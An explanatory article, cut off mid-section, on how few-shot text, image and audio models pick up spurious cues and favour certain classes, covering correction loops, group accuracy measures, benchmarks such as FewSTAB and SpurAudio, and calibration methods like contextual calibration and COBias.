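# Using explanations to find and correct spurious cues in models trained on few examples

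## What is a spurious cue, and what is a correction loop?

A spurious cue is an input feature that correlates with a label in a model's training examples but does not determine that label. A model can learn to predict from the cue, and it then makes mistakes on inputs where the cue and the label don't occur together. In a correction loop, a developer produces explanations of the model's predictions, someone judges from them whether the model relies on the right features, and the developer retrains the model based on that judgment and tests it again. Both ideas are important for few-shot models, which a developer fits to a new task using between a few and about a hundred labelled examples. In a sample that small, many words or image details will correlate with a label by chance.

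### A film title as evidence of praise

*A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts texts into positive and negative. It was built by further training RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 50 film reviews, half of them positive. One of the positive reviews contained the sentence "Soylent Green is a wild movie that I enjoyed very much", and the model treated the film's title, *Soylent Green*, as evidence of praise. The title is a spurious cue. It appeared next to praise in the training data, but a reviewer who hated the film would have used it too.

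A few-shot model learns its task from labelled examples called the support set, which here is the 50 reviews. The term is common in image classification. In *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) distinguish the support set from the query set, the examples on which the developer then tests the model. They call a task with C classes and N support examples per class a C-way N-shot task, so the film task is 2-way and 25-shot. They illustrate a spurious cue with a support image of a bird on a tree branch. A classifier can learn to rely on the branch instead of the head, tail and wings, and then fail on birds standing in a field.

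A rationale is the set of words or image regions that justify the correct label. In the *Soylent Green* sentence, the rationale consists of words like "enjoyed". Lu and colleagues paid annotators to mark rationales under fairly strict rules. Annotators had to mark all of a phrase such as "not great", and they could not mark scores such as "10 stars", because other review sites use other scales.

A biased class is a different fault, in which the model predicts a class too often or too rarely, so that its accuracy on that class differs sharply from its accuracy on the others. This can happen without any single word being responsible. Suppose 50 of 100 new reviews are positive, and the film classifier labels 70 as positive, including those 50. It then gets every positive review right but only 60 percent of the negative ones.

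Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with a widely used image problem, telling waterbirds from landbirds. Developers normally want the model to use the bird's features, so the background is spurious. If they wanted it to decide by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious. Under the survey's formal definition, a correlation between the label and an input feature is spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. A shortcut results when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

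Spurious cues also differ in where they come from. The correlation between waterbirds and water exists in the world, because waterbirds spend more time near water. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures comes from how someone collected the data. The film title is closer to the signature, but it can become a cue even when the data was collected carefully, because 50 reviews are too few for most films to appear in both classes. More reviews would probably remove the title's correlation with the class, but more photographs of the same sort would not remove the water's.

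### Three ways to learn from a support set

A developer can use a support set by training a small classifier on top of a pretrained model, fine-tuning the model itself, or placing the examples in a prompt. Each method changes something different inside the model. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, ran all three on text classification with 2 to 10 examples per class.

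With the small classifier, the developer leaves the pretrained model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged and fits only the classifier. The pretrained model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (384 to 4,096 of them in Qu's models), and the classifier learns to separate the classes using those numbers. Logistic regression is a typical choice. A simpler classifier averages the embeddings of each class and assigns a new text to the class with the nearest average. In Qu's measurements, fitting and predicting on one dataset took well under a tenth of a second.

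Fine-tuning, which Lu and colleagues used with RoBERTa, changes the weights of the model itself. The simplest form updates all of them. Variants such as LoRA require less compute. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, together with a new output layer. Another method in Qu's comparison, SetFit, first tunes the embedding model on pairs of support examples and then fits a small classifier to the resulting embeddings.

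With in-context learning, the developer puts the labelled examples in the model's prompt, followed by the new case, and the model's weights don't change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on the language model GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples in this way. The support set exists only in the prompt, so if the developer deletes an example, it no longer influences the next query. Developers can also combine prompting with fine-tuning. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) describes fine-tuning on inputs that already contain a prompt and worked examples. With small support sets, prompt-based fine-tuning did much better than standard fine-tuning.

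None of these methods is always best. On the two datasets where Qu could run every method, prompting a small open model beat both SetFit and LoRA by a wide margin at 2 or 3 examples per class, but by 10 per class at least one of them matched or beat prompting. Prompting was impractical on a dataset with 150 classes, because ten examples of each would have put 1,500 examples in every prompt. The prompted model had only 3 billion parameters, so with a stronger model the other methods may well catch up at a different number of examples.

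The same examples can teach a model different things depending on whether they are put in the prompt or used for fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts about fictional celebrities in each of these ways. When the training sentences put the name before the description, the fine-tuned model could almost never pick the name given the description, whereas the model with the same sentences in its prompt was nearly always right. These tests were about facts, and this training set had 3,600 examples, so they don't show whether prompting or fine-tuning is less prone to spurious cues. But they give developers a reason not to assume that a support set that worked well in a prompt will also work well for fine-tuning.

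### The correction loop, and who does what

Published versions of the loop divide it up differently. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of work on text models, count three steps: explain, collect feedback, update. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, count four, which are to reveal the bias, model it, revise the network and re-evaluate. Written out in full, with the initial training included, the work comes to five:

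1. The developer trains the model on the support set.
2. The developer runs an explanation method on the model's predictions. The method may score each part of the input by its contribution (an attribution), find a minimal change that flips the prediction (a counterfactual explanation), or look inside the network for a direction that stands for a recognisable feature (a concept direction). For the film reviews, Lu and colleagues removed phrases and measured how far the prediction moved.
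3. Someone who knows the subject judges the explanations against the rationale. In the film case, annotators looked for phrases that the model used and should not have, such as "Soylent Green", and for phrases that it should have used and did not.
4. The developer corrects the model. Lu and colleagues added copies of the review with "Gang Orange" or "Village Spring" in place of the title and the positive label unchanged, then retrained. Further training with this aim is corrective fine-tuning. Where the support set sits in a prompt there is nothing to retrain, and the developer edits the prompt.
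5. The developer retests the model, preferably on examples where cue and label disagree, and returns to the second step if problems remain.

The third step most needs a person, who need not be the developer. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni separate the model developer from the feedback provider for this reason. A developer can judge film reviews, but a model that classifies medical records calls for doctors. After release, users can be the judges, as when an email program shows why it chose a folder for a message and lets the user object. Ideally, according to Pahde and colleagues, developers and domain experts would judge together. In experiments, the judge is sometimes another model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a method in which a human expert would normally check the explanations, but an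 unbiased "oracle" model can replace the expert to make large experiments repeatable. An oracle avoids the errors people make when they get tired or misread an image, so results obtained with one may somewhat overstate how well the loop works.

A correction loop may need more than one pass. In an early example that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe, crowd workers saw explanations of ten predictions by a topic classifier and marked the words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. After each of three such rounds, it performed better on new text. *Reveal to Revise* (2023), the original version of the framework that Pahde and colleagues extend, describes the loop as an algorithm that repeats until it detects no more weaknesses. If the explanations fail to show a cue, the loop ends with the model still using it.

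### Why overall accuracy misleads

The retest in the fifth step needs a measure that a spurious cue cannot inflate. The cue can inflate ordinary accuracy on held-out data, because these data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same cue. The usual remedy is to split the test examples into groups whose members share both a class and a cue value, such as "waterbird on land". *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used such groups for both images and text. A minority group is one that is rare in training and whose cue points to the wrong class.

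Take a classifier that ignores the bird and goes entirely by the background, and test it on 1,000 photographs:

| Group | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 490 | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 10 | 0% |
| Landbird on land | 490 | 100% |

The classifier gets 980 of the 1,000 right, an overall accuracy of 98 percent. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four figures in the last column, which is 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, 0 percent. Accuracy by class would not have exposed the problem either, because the classifier is right about 490 of 500 waterbirds and 490 of 500 landbirds. It also predicts each class exactly 500 times, so it isn't biased toward either class. A developer therefore has to check for spurious cues and biased classes separately.

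These proportions are not far-fetched. Delzer and Bender built most of their training sets in versions with just this split, 49, 1, 1 and 49 percent, and chose average group accuracy as their main measure because the large groups dominate the overall figure. Real classifiers seldom ignore the bird completely, but the gap can still be wide. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a standard image network on 4,795 bird pictures, of which only 56 showed waterbirds on land. It reached 97.3 percent average accuracy on new pictures and 60.0 percent in its worst group. (Their "average accuracy" is an average over pictures, not over groups.)

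Group measures require someone to know what the cue is and record which examples contain it. The minority groups also have to be large enough to measure. In Delzer and Bender's validation sets of 200 images, the smallest group had two members, so its accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. The problem is worse in the film title example, where the relevant group is negative reviews that mention *Soylent Green*. If the support set has none, the developer must find some or write them.

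### Where the idea came from

The name "explanatory debugging" goes back to *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010). Its program sorted segments of research transcripts into categories, though most studies supply too little data to train a model reliably for this. It used a variant of naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, and listed the words behind each prediction. Users could delete a reason or add their own. Of four versions tried on 74 people, only one improved the classifier significantly. That version showed the program's confidence and whether it was predicting one category far too often. The average gain was 18 percent over a classifier that learned from users' label changes alone, but individual results ranged from 33 percent worse to 204 percent better. With the other versions, many of the users' corrections did more harm than good.

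Researchers applied the loop to neural networks later. Among the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed in 2021, the earliest used naive Bayes, one from 2020 used convolutional networks, and two used pretrained language models such as BERT. Pahde and colleagues have since run the loop on image networks, including Vision Transformers, for tasks such as detecting skin cancer, and on networks that analyze heart recordings.

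## Why do models trained on few examples learn spurious cues?

A short calculation shows that a cue unrelated to the class often matches every label in a support set by chance when there are one or two examples per class, but almost never when there are ten. However, experiments find that models keep using spurious cues as support sets grow, mainly because many cues in real data don't match the labels purely by chance.

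### How many cues fit by chance

Take a task with two classes and k support examples of each, and a cue that is present in half of all inputs, whatever their class. The cue separates the classes perfectly if every example of the first class has it and no example of the second class does. Each of the 2k examples meets its condition with probability 1/2, so all of them do with probability (1/2)^(2k). The reverse pattern, where only the second class has the cue, is equally likely and equally useful to a model. Adding the two gives

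P = 2 × (1/2)^(2k) = 2^(1−2k).

Multiplying P by the number of candidate cues gives the number that should separate the classes on average. For 1,000 independent cues:

| Examples per class (k) | Probability for one cue | Expected number among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 125 |
| 3 | 1 in 32 | 31 |
| 5 | 1 in 512 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.002 |

With five examples per class, the probability that at least one of the 1,000 cues separates the classes is still about 86 percent. With ten per class, it is about 0.2 percent.

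A thousand candidate cues is a plausible number. Zheng and colleagues ran a captioning model over the test images of miniImageNet, a standard set of small photographs, and extracted 1,111 different nouns and adjectives from the captions. Most such features occur in far fewer than half of the images, though, and rarer cues separate the classes less often. If a cue is present in a share p of inputs, the probability that it separates two classes by chance, with k examples of each, is 2[p(1−p)]^k, which is highest when p is 1/2. A cue found in a tenth of inputs separates five examples per class about once in 85,000 tries.

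A cue can mislead a model without matching the labels perfectly. With ten examples per class, about 12 of the 1,000 cues in the table will still match the labels, or their exact reverse, on at least 16 of the 20 examples. Rare words are a separate problem, because a word that occurs in only one support example always appears with a single class. If *Soylent Green* came up in only one of the 50 film reviews, it was far from separating the classes, yet every review that mentioned it was positive. A word that occurs in two of the 50 reviews has about an even chance of appearing in the same class both times. A larger support set doesn't solve the problem, because it adds new words that occur only once.

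### What the calculation leaves out

Real cues are correlated. A photograph of a lake, for example, often also contains reflections, reeds and a blue tint. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of cues that separate the classes in a support set, but it makes those cues occur together. Many support sets therefore contain none, while an unlucky one contains several that all support the same predictions.

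Biased sampling matters more. The calculation assumes that the cue is equally common in both classes, but a background such as water is more common behind waterbirds. If a cue occurs in 90 percent of one class and 10 percent of the other, it perfectly separates ten examples per class with probability 0.81^10, or about 12 percent, compared with 1 in 524,288 for a cue unrelated to the class. On average, the cue matches the label on 18 of the 20 examples, and more examples from the same source only strengthen the evidence for it.

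Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derived how much such a cue should sway a model that has fitted its training data well. The cue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a class, namely

λ = log(share of that class with the cue ÷ share of the other class with the cue).

With shares of 90 and 10 percent, the ratio is 9, so the cue multiplies the odds by 9 and raises a probability of 50 percent to 90 percent. If the cue is equally common in both classes, λ is zero and the cue has no effect on the prediction. The derivation assumes that the cue is independent of the relevant content within each class and that it occurs in both classes. Small support sets often violate the second assumption. For example, a title found in one positive review and no negative ones has an infinite ratio, and its actual effect on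 predictions depends on the pretrained model and how it is trained.

The calculation also treats all matching features alike, but models learn some more readily than others. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), networks learned a shortcut more readily the more closely it tracked the label. Some features are also easier for a model to learn from the outset. A preference for simple features is a common explanation for shortcuts, though the evidence for it in language models is mixed. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labelled examples in which two features fitted the labels equally well. One prompt contained positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. The researchers then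 tested the models on texts where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

Both the base version and the version trained to follow instructions generally relied on sentiment rather than simpler features such as length or the final punctuation mark. In tasks with two passages, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the base version tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version used the intended relationship between the passages. Neither version had a clear preference in a test on toxic comments. So models don't always prefer features that look simple to people. Few-shot learning depends on models having preferences, because 16 examples seldom fully specify a task, and it goes wrong when a model prefers a feature the developer didn't intend.

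### Image classifiers tested on images that break the cue

To measure how much few-shot image classifiers rely on cues in their support sets, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called FewSTAB. It constructs each task as follows:

1. A captioning model describes the available images, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives as attributes.
2. For each class in the task, the program picks at random an attribute that some images of the class have and others lack.
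3. It fills the support set with images that have their own class's attribute and none of the attributes picked for the other classes.
4. It picks query images that lack their own class's attribute and, where enough such images exist, have the attribute of another class.

If the support set contains blue vases and green bowls, for example, a suitable query image is a green vase. Among suitable images, the program prioritizes those with the fewest other common attributes, so that a classifier can't answer correctly using a different cue.

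Zheng and colleagues trained ten few-shot methods on each of three datasets and tested them on 3,000 tasks, each with five classes and 15 query images per class. They recorded the accuracy on the worst class in each task, averaged this over the tasks, and compared it with the same measure on randomly drawn tasks. ProtoNet, which classifies by the nearest average embedding, gives a typical picture:

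| Dataset | Support images per class | Worst-class accuracy, random tasks | Worst-class accuracy, FewSTAB tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 21.96% | 14.03% | 7.93 |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 51.95% | 32.07% | 19.88 |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 27.13% | 14.50% | 12.63 |
| tieredImageNet | 5 | 62.53% | 30.95% | 31.58 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 1 | 46.61% | 34.62% | 11.99 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 5 | 75.68% | 60.06% | 15.62 |

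Every method's accuracy fell on every dataset. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, it fell more with five support images than with one. Both exceptions involved the method BOIL, whose worst-class accuracy was so low with five images that it could not fall much further.

This doesn't contradict the chance calculation, in which five examples per class leave far fewer cues than one, because FewSTAB deliberately picks examples that contain the cue. In a single image of a blue vase, the color is only one of many features that go with the label, along with the table, the wall and the lighting. When all five vases are blue but stand in different rooms, the other details vary and the color stays the same. The average of the five embeddings will therefore represent blueness more clearly than it represents any one room. Zheng and colleagues give essentially this reason, noting that a single sample per class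 gives them little control over which correlation the classifier learns.

Accuracy may also fall less with one support image because those classifiers start out so inaccurate that their scores can't fall very far. ProtoNet lost 36 percent of its starting accuracy on miniImageNet with one image and 38 percent with five, and on the bird dataset it lost a smaller share with five images than with one. FewSTAB therefore clearly shows that classifiers with five examples per class still depend on the cue, but it is weaker evidence that they depend on it more than classifiers with one.

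Accuracy also falls further when a cue points to the wrong class than when it is only missing. When Zheng and colleagues used query images that lacked their own class's attribute, average worst-class accuracy on miniImageNet fell by 5.1 points. It fell by 13.3 points when the images also carried another class's attribute, and by 15.1 when the selection also favored images with few other common attributes. Some of the fall may have a different cause, because a search for atypical images will probably find some that are hard to recognize for other reasons. The captions are also imperfect. Replacing the captioning model changed many of the attributes but hardly changed the ranking of the ten methods, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact size of any fall.

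Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) built the *MetaCoCo* benchmark by searching the web for phrases such as "dog on grass" and having annotators check the results. It contains 175,637 images of 100 classes in 155 contexts. The few-shot methods they tested did worse when the support and query images came from different contexts. A deeper image network didn't always help.

### Sounds and their backgrounds

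The networks in these image tests were small by current standards, so the tests leave open whether better pretraining solves the problem. The most recent evidence comes from audio. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixes sounds such as coughing with unrelated background noise, such as a vacuum cleaner, that is 8 decibels quieter. After two annotators removed unclear mixtures, 16,378 clips remained. In a matched task, the support and query clips of a class have the same backgrounds. In a mismatched task, the backgrounds change, and a query clip may have a background previously paired with another class.

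The researchers paired large pretrained audio models with 11 classifiers, leaving the pretrained weights unchanged. One of the models, Qwen2-Audio-7B, is a language model with 7 billion parameters that also takes sound as input. With a ProtoNet classifier and five support clips per class, its accuracy fell from 94.7 percent in matched tasks to 85.0 percent in mismatched ones, so errors nearly tripled. Accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points on three other large audio models. Large models still reached much higher accuracy overall than small networks. None of these four is among the newest models, but the results show that weak encoders are not the only ones that pick up background cues.

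Abu Ayoub and colleagues also compared one and five support clips per class. With a small convolutional network, ProtoNet's accuracy fell by 2.3 points with one clip and by 10.8 points with five. These falls are 4 and 15 percent of the starting accuracy, so low accuracy with one clip can't explain the difference in this case. The researchers suggest that extra examples can reinforce a model's reliance on the background when the background is closely correlated with the class. A few methods showed no fall with one clip per class.

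To check that the background was responsible, they also tested the classifiers on query clips with no background. Accuracy was higher than with mismatched backgrounds but lower than with matched ones. If the classifiers had relied only on the main sound, removing the matching background should not have lowered their accuracy.

The choice of classifier made more difference than the choice of pretrained model. Proto-LP, which links similar query clips to each other and spreads labels through the resulting network, lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points on the four large models, while Hela-VFA lost 14 to 19. However, Proto-LP needs a batch of test clips at once, so a developer can't use it on single cases as they arrive. Abu Ayoub and colleagues attribute the difference between classifiers to how background changes affect embeddings. They found that a change of background mostly alters an embedding's length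 rather than its direction, so a classifier that compares absolute distances treats the change as a difference in class. This can't be the full explanation, because Baseline++, which compares only directions, lost 9 to 12 points on the large models, about as much as ProtoNet.

### Fine-tuning can undo what pretraining taught

Fine-tuning sometimes removes a pretrained model's resistance to a cue. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, using RoBERTa and the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They phrased the task as filling in a missing word ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), which let them test the model before fine-tuning it on 16 to 512 examples per label.

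The cue was word overlap. In ordinary training data for this task, a sentence whose words all appear in the other sentence usually follows from it, and counterexamples are scarce. But "the cat chased the mouse" doesn't imply "the mouse chased the cat". Before fine-tuning, the model scored 51.1 percent on ordinary test pairs and 62.6 percent on HANS, a test set of pairs with overlapping words. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, its accuracy rose to 84.3 percent on the ordinary pairs and fell to 54.8 percent on HANS. The HANS average understates the change, because overlap gives the right answer for half of the pairs. On the HANS pairs with the plainest kind of overlap, accuracy reached 100 percent where the cue was right and dropped below 10 percent where it was wrong.

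The model's performance also declined on a second task, recognizing duplicate questions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 51.8 to 29.6 on question pairs that share many words but don't necessarily mean the same thing. The largest training sets here exceed what most people would call few-shot, but the decline was gradual over the whole range, and it depended more on the number of examples than on the length of training. Utama and colleagues regard it as a form of forgetting, in which fine-tuning fits the weights too closely to a small dataset with almost no counterexamples. In support of this, a penalty for moving the weights far from their pretrained values brought the HANS score back up to 60.2 percent.

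### Cues in prompts

Putting the support set in a prompt avoids this kind of forgetting, since the weights don't change, but a model can still pick up a cue. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, put four labelled examples in a prompt and added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to every example with one of the two labels. They then added the same sentence to test examples with the other label. On sentences from film reviews, the accuracy of OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, fell from 96.0 to 62.3 percent. With the marked prompt and ordinary test reviews, accuracy changed by only about 4 points, so the drop wasn't merely the result of a confusing prompt.

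Marking just one of eight examples lowered performance, and by more than marking all four examples of the label. This fits the earlier point about rare words, since a phrase that occurs once always appears with a single class. Writing style also worked as a cue, for example when the examples with one label imitated Shakespeare. Unlike in the image and sound experiments, more examples generally helped. For most models, performance fell most with two examples in the prompt and less with up to eight.

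Tang and colleagues also reported that larger models relied on the cues more, though their results were mixed. Adding the sentence to film reviews lowered OPT-1.3B's score by 21.8 points and OPT-13B's by 33.7. On product reviews, however, the smaller model lost 49.8 points and the larger one 34.6, and when the task was to extract a film director's name, larger OPT models mostly lost less than OPT-1.3B did. The smallest GPT-2 model looked robust in some tests largely because it was performing near chance to begin with. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), cites several studies in which larger models were more prone to shortcuts and others in which size didn't help. Some of these studies concern biases that a model has before it sees any examples, such as a preference for certain label words. A likely reason for larger models' greater reliance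 on cues is that they are better at learning new rules from examples in a prompt, including accidental ones.

Newer models still sometimes follow misleading examples. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Gemini 2.0 model and a Qwen model, all trained to reason at length before answering. One prompt gave easy multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then a harder question with the square next to an option that might be wrong. Another contained an example with the wrong label. Across seven types of cue, including some that had nothing to do with examples, the models switched to the suggested answer roughly 10 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 1 to 5 percent from random variation. The black square is a debatable test because it marks the right answer in every example, so a model may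 reasonably conclude that the user wants it to follow the square.

Models that work with images also rely on spurious cues outside few-shot learning. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about pictures and found that even the best often relied on spurious correlations.

There is also some evidence about where cues take effect in a language model. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with cues that included black squares and wrongly labelled examples. Earlier work had linked cue following to a few attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a prompt to another. After training the models to ignore one type of cue, a suggested answer, they reset these heads to the values they have when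 the prompt contains no cue. This corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors caused by cues, most of which came from the other types of cue. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 percent. The heads already carry cues to the answer after pretraining, before a developer supplies any support set.

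## Why does a few-shot model favour some classes?

A few-shot model can favour a class because it is biased towards that label whatever the input, or because a spurious cue leads it to assign particular inputs to that class. Adjusting the model's output probabilities often corrects the general bias but doesn't stop the model from relying on the cue, so a developer needs to know which cause is responsible.

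### Two causes behind the same confusion table

Suppose a developer tests two film-review classifiers on 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. In each class, 40 reviews mention a film whose title was a spurious cue for praise in the support set. One classifier has a general preference for "positive", and the other relies on the title. Both can produce the same confusion table, which counts the predictions for each true class:

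| True class | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95 | 5 |
| Negative | 40 | 60 |

Counting the reviews with and without the title separately reveals the difference:

| Reviews | Number | Predicted positive, general preference | Predicted positive, reliance on title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with title | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Positive, without title | 60 | 57 | 55 |
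| Negative, with title | 40 | 16 | 36 |
| Negative, without title | 60 | 24 | 4 |

The classifier with the general preference mislabels 40 percent of the negative reviews, whether or not they mention the film. The one that relies on the title mislabels 90 percent of the negative reviews that mention the film and about 7 percent of the rest.

A developer can correct the general preference by requiring a higher probability before accepting "positive". This works poorly against the cue, because a threshold high enough to correct the 36 negative reviews would probably also reject many positive reviews that don't mention the film. The log-odds show why:

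log-odds of "positive" = evidence in the review + b + λc.

Here b is the general preference, λ is the strength of the cue, and c is 1 if the review contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting b from every prediction removes the general preference, but subtracting the same number from every prediction can't remove λc, because λc differs between reviews.

A developer can estimate b by giving the model an input with no content and seeing which label it favours. They can test for a suspected cue by adding it to inputs from other classes, as Tang and colleagues did with their planted sentence, and seeing whether the predictions change. If they don't know the cue, they first need an attribution or another explanation to find it.

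### Three label preferences in prompted models

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) found that GPT-3 generally favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and labels that are common words.

The preference for frequent labels can make a single example worse than none. On DBpedia, a dataset of short encyclopedia texts in 14 classes, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was 36.0 percent accurate with no examples but only 25.9 percent accurate with one. The model often repeated the class of that example.

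The preference for recent labels can outweigh the preference for frequent ones. When a prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by one negative one, the same model labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. In a prompt with two examples, swapping their order reduced accuracy from 88.5 to 51.3 percent.

The third preference comes from pretraining. GPT-3 predicted the DBpedia class "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the classes are the same size. Across the 14 classes, how often the model predicted a label correlated moderately (0.67) with how common that label is on the web.

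Zhao and colleagues found that these preferences typically combine into a simple shift in the model's output. With one film-review prompt, the model gave "positive" too high a probability for almost every review, but it still ranked the reviews well. Raising the threshold for "positive" from 50 to 68 percent would have brought its accuracy to 94 percent.

### Contextual calibration

Choosing that threshold directly would require extra labelled reviews. Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without them. The developer keeps the prompt's examples but replaces the new case with something meaningless, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give every label the same probability. The developer then divides each label's probability for a real input by its probability for the meaningless one:

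q = Wp, where W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹.

Each label i gets a score q_i = p_i ÷ p_cf,i, where p_i is the label's probability for the real input and p_cf,i is its probability for the content-free input. The model predicts the label with the largest score.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, "N/A" received 61.8 percent for "positive" and therefore 38.2 percent for "negative". Suppose a real review gets 55 and 45 percent. The calibrated values are

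- positive: 0.55 ÷ 0.618 = 0.89
- negative: 0.45 ÷ 0.382 = 1.18

so the prediction changes to "negative". Rescaled to add up to 1, the values are 43 and 57 percent. With this prompt, a review now needs more than 61.8 percent to count as positive. Because the preference depends on the examples, their order and the format, a developer has to repeat the measurement for each new prompt. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three content-free inputs, which worked better than relying on "N/A" alone.

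Calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on a dataset of news topics from 61.0 to 85.9 percent with four examples in the prompt. It added less than one percentage point on film reviews, where the model already scored 93.6 percent.

Newer models of moderate size can still have strong label preferences. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3 and Qwen3.5. Their standard prompts alternated examples from the two classes, and they varied the words used as labels. Given the same eight example film reviews, Qwen3.5 labelled 48 percent of new reviews "strong" when the labels were "strong" and "weak", but labelled all of them "kind" when the labels were "kind" and "cruel". Even with the labels "positive" and "negative", Llama-3 labelled 91 percent of a balanced set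 "positive".

This last result is surprisingly poor, since the largest GPT-3 model scored 95.6 percent on the same dataset with eight examples. The prompt template, which contained no instructions, may be part of the problem. An earlier version with a space after the final colon produced preferences in different directions. The results show that newer models can still have strong preferences, but not how common these are with well-designed prompts.

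Guo and Yuan's results also suggest that common words and recent labels only partly explain these preferences. Where one label word was much more frequent than the other, the models favored the more frequent one in only 7 of 14 cases. The label a model favored without any examples was a better guide, matching its later preference in 33 of 45 cases. Some of the models' preferences also alternated as Guo and Yuan added examples one at a time, but in the opposite direction from what a preference for the most recent label would produce.

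Contextual calibration repaired only 16 of 45 cases in which a model gave one label to at least 80 percent of inputs. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average log-odds over a batch of test inputs, restored the balance between labels in all 45 cases but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the model's scores contained no useful information about the class after the preference was removed. Guo and Yuan's test sets were half positive and half negative, which suits batch calibration. If 90 percent of the inputs were positive, subtracting the average could create a bias toward "negative".

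A model's preference for a class can also depend on the length of its label. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this bias and corrects it by calibrating the probability of the whole label. Guo and Yuan tried this correction on 15 cases of extreme preference, and it fixed none of them.

### Measuring the imbalance with COBias

When there are more than two classes, a developer needs a measure of how unevenly the model treats them. Lin and You (2024), in *COBias and Debias*, proposed COBias, the average absolute difference in accuracy over all pairs of classes. For N classes with accuracies A₁ to A_N,

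COBias = [2 ÷ (N(N − 1))] × Σ |A_i − A_j|, summed over all pairs i < j.

Suppose a model is right on 90, 70 and 20 percent of the examples in three equally large classes. Its overall accuracy is 60 percent. The accuracies differ by 20, 70 and 50 points between pairs of classes, so COBias, the average of these differences, is 140 ÷ 3, or about 46.7 points. A model that scores 60 percent on every class has the same overall accuracy but a COBias of zero. A model that is wrong every time also has a COBias of zero, so COBias is only useful alongside accuracy.

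Overall accuracy can hide a weak class, especially when there are many classes. Lin, Wang and You (2025), in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, report that the language model Llama-2-13B reached 88 percent overall accuracy on DBpedia but only 28 percent on the class Nature. With 14 classes of equal size, 28 percent accuracy on one class lowers the overall figure by only about 5 points. In the earlier tests by Lin and You, the same model averaged 44 percent accuracy on Nature over three prompts, and it most often misclassified Nature texts as Transportation.

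Lin and You's first correction multiplies each class's probability by a weight, as contextual calibration does, but it uses a search program and labelled examples to look for weights that give both high accuracy and low COBias. On DBpedia, it raised average accuracy on Nature from 44 to 89 percent, and accuracy on Transportation also rose, from 78 to 87 percent.

On a dataset of news articles, Llama-2-13B without the weights labelled 822 of 1,240 Technology articles as Business and got only 19 percent right. The weights raised accuracy on Technology articles to 84 percent but lowered it on Business articles from 97 to 85 percent.

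### Corrections for particular ranges of probability

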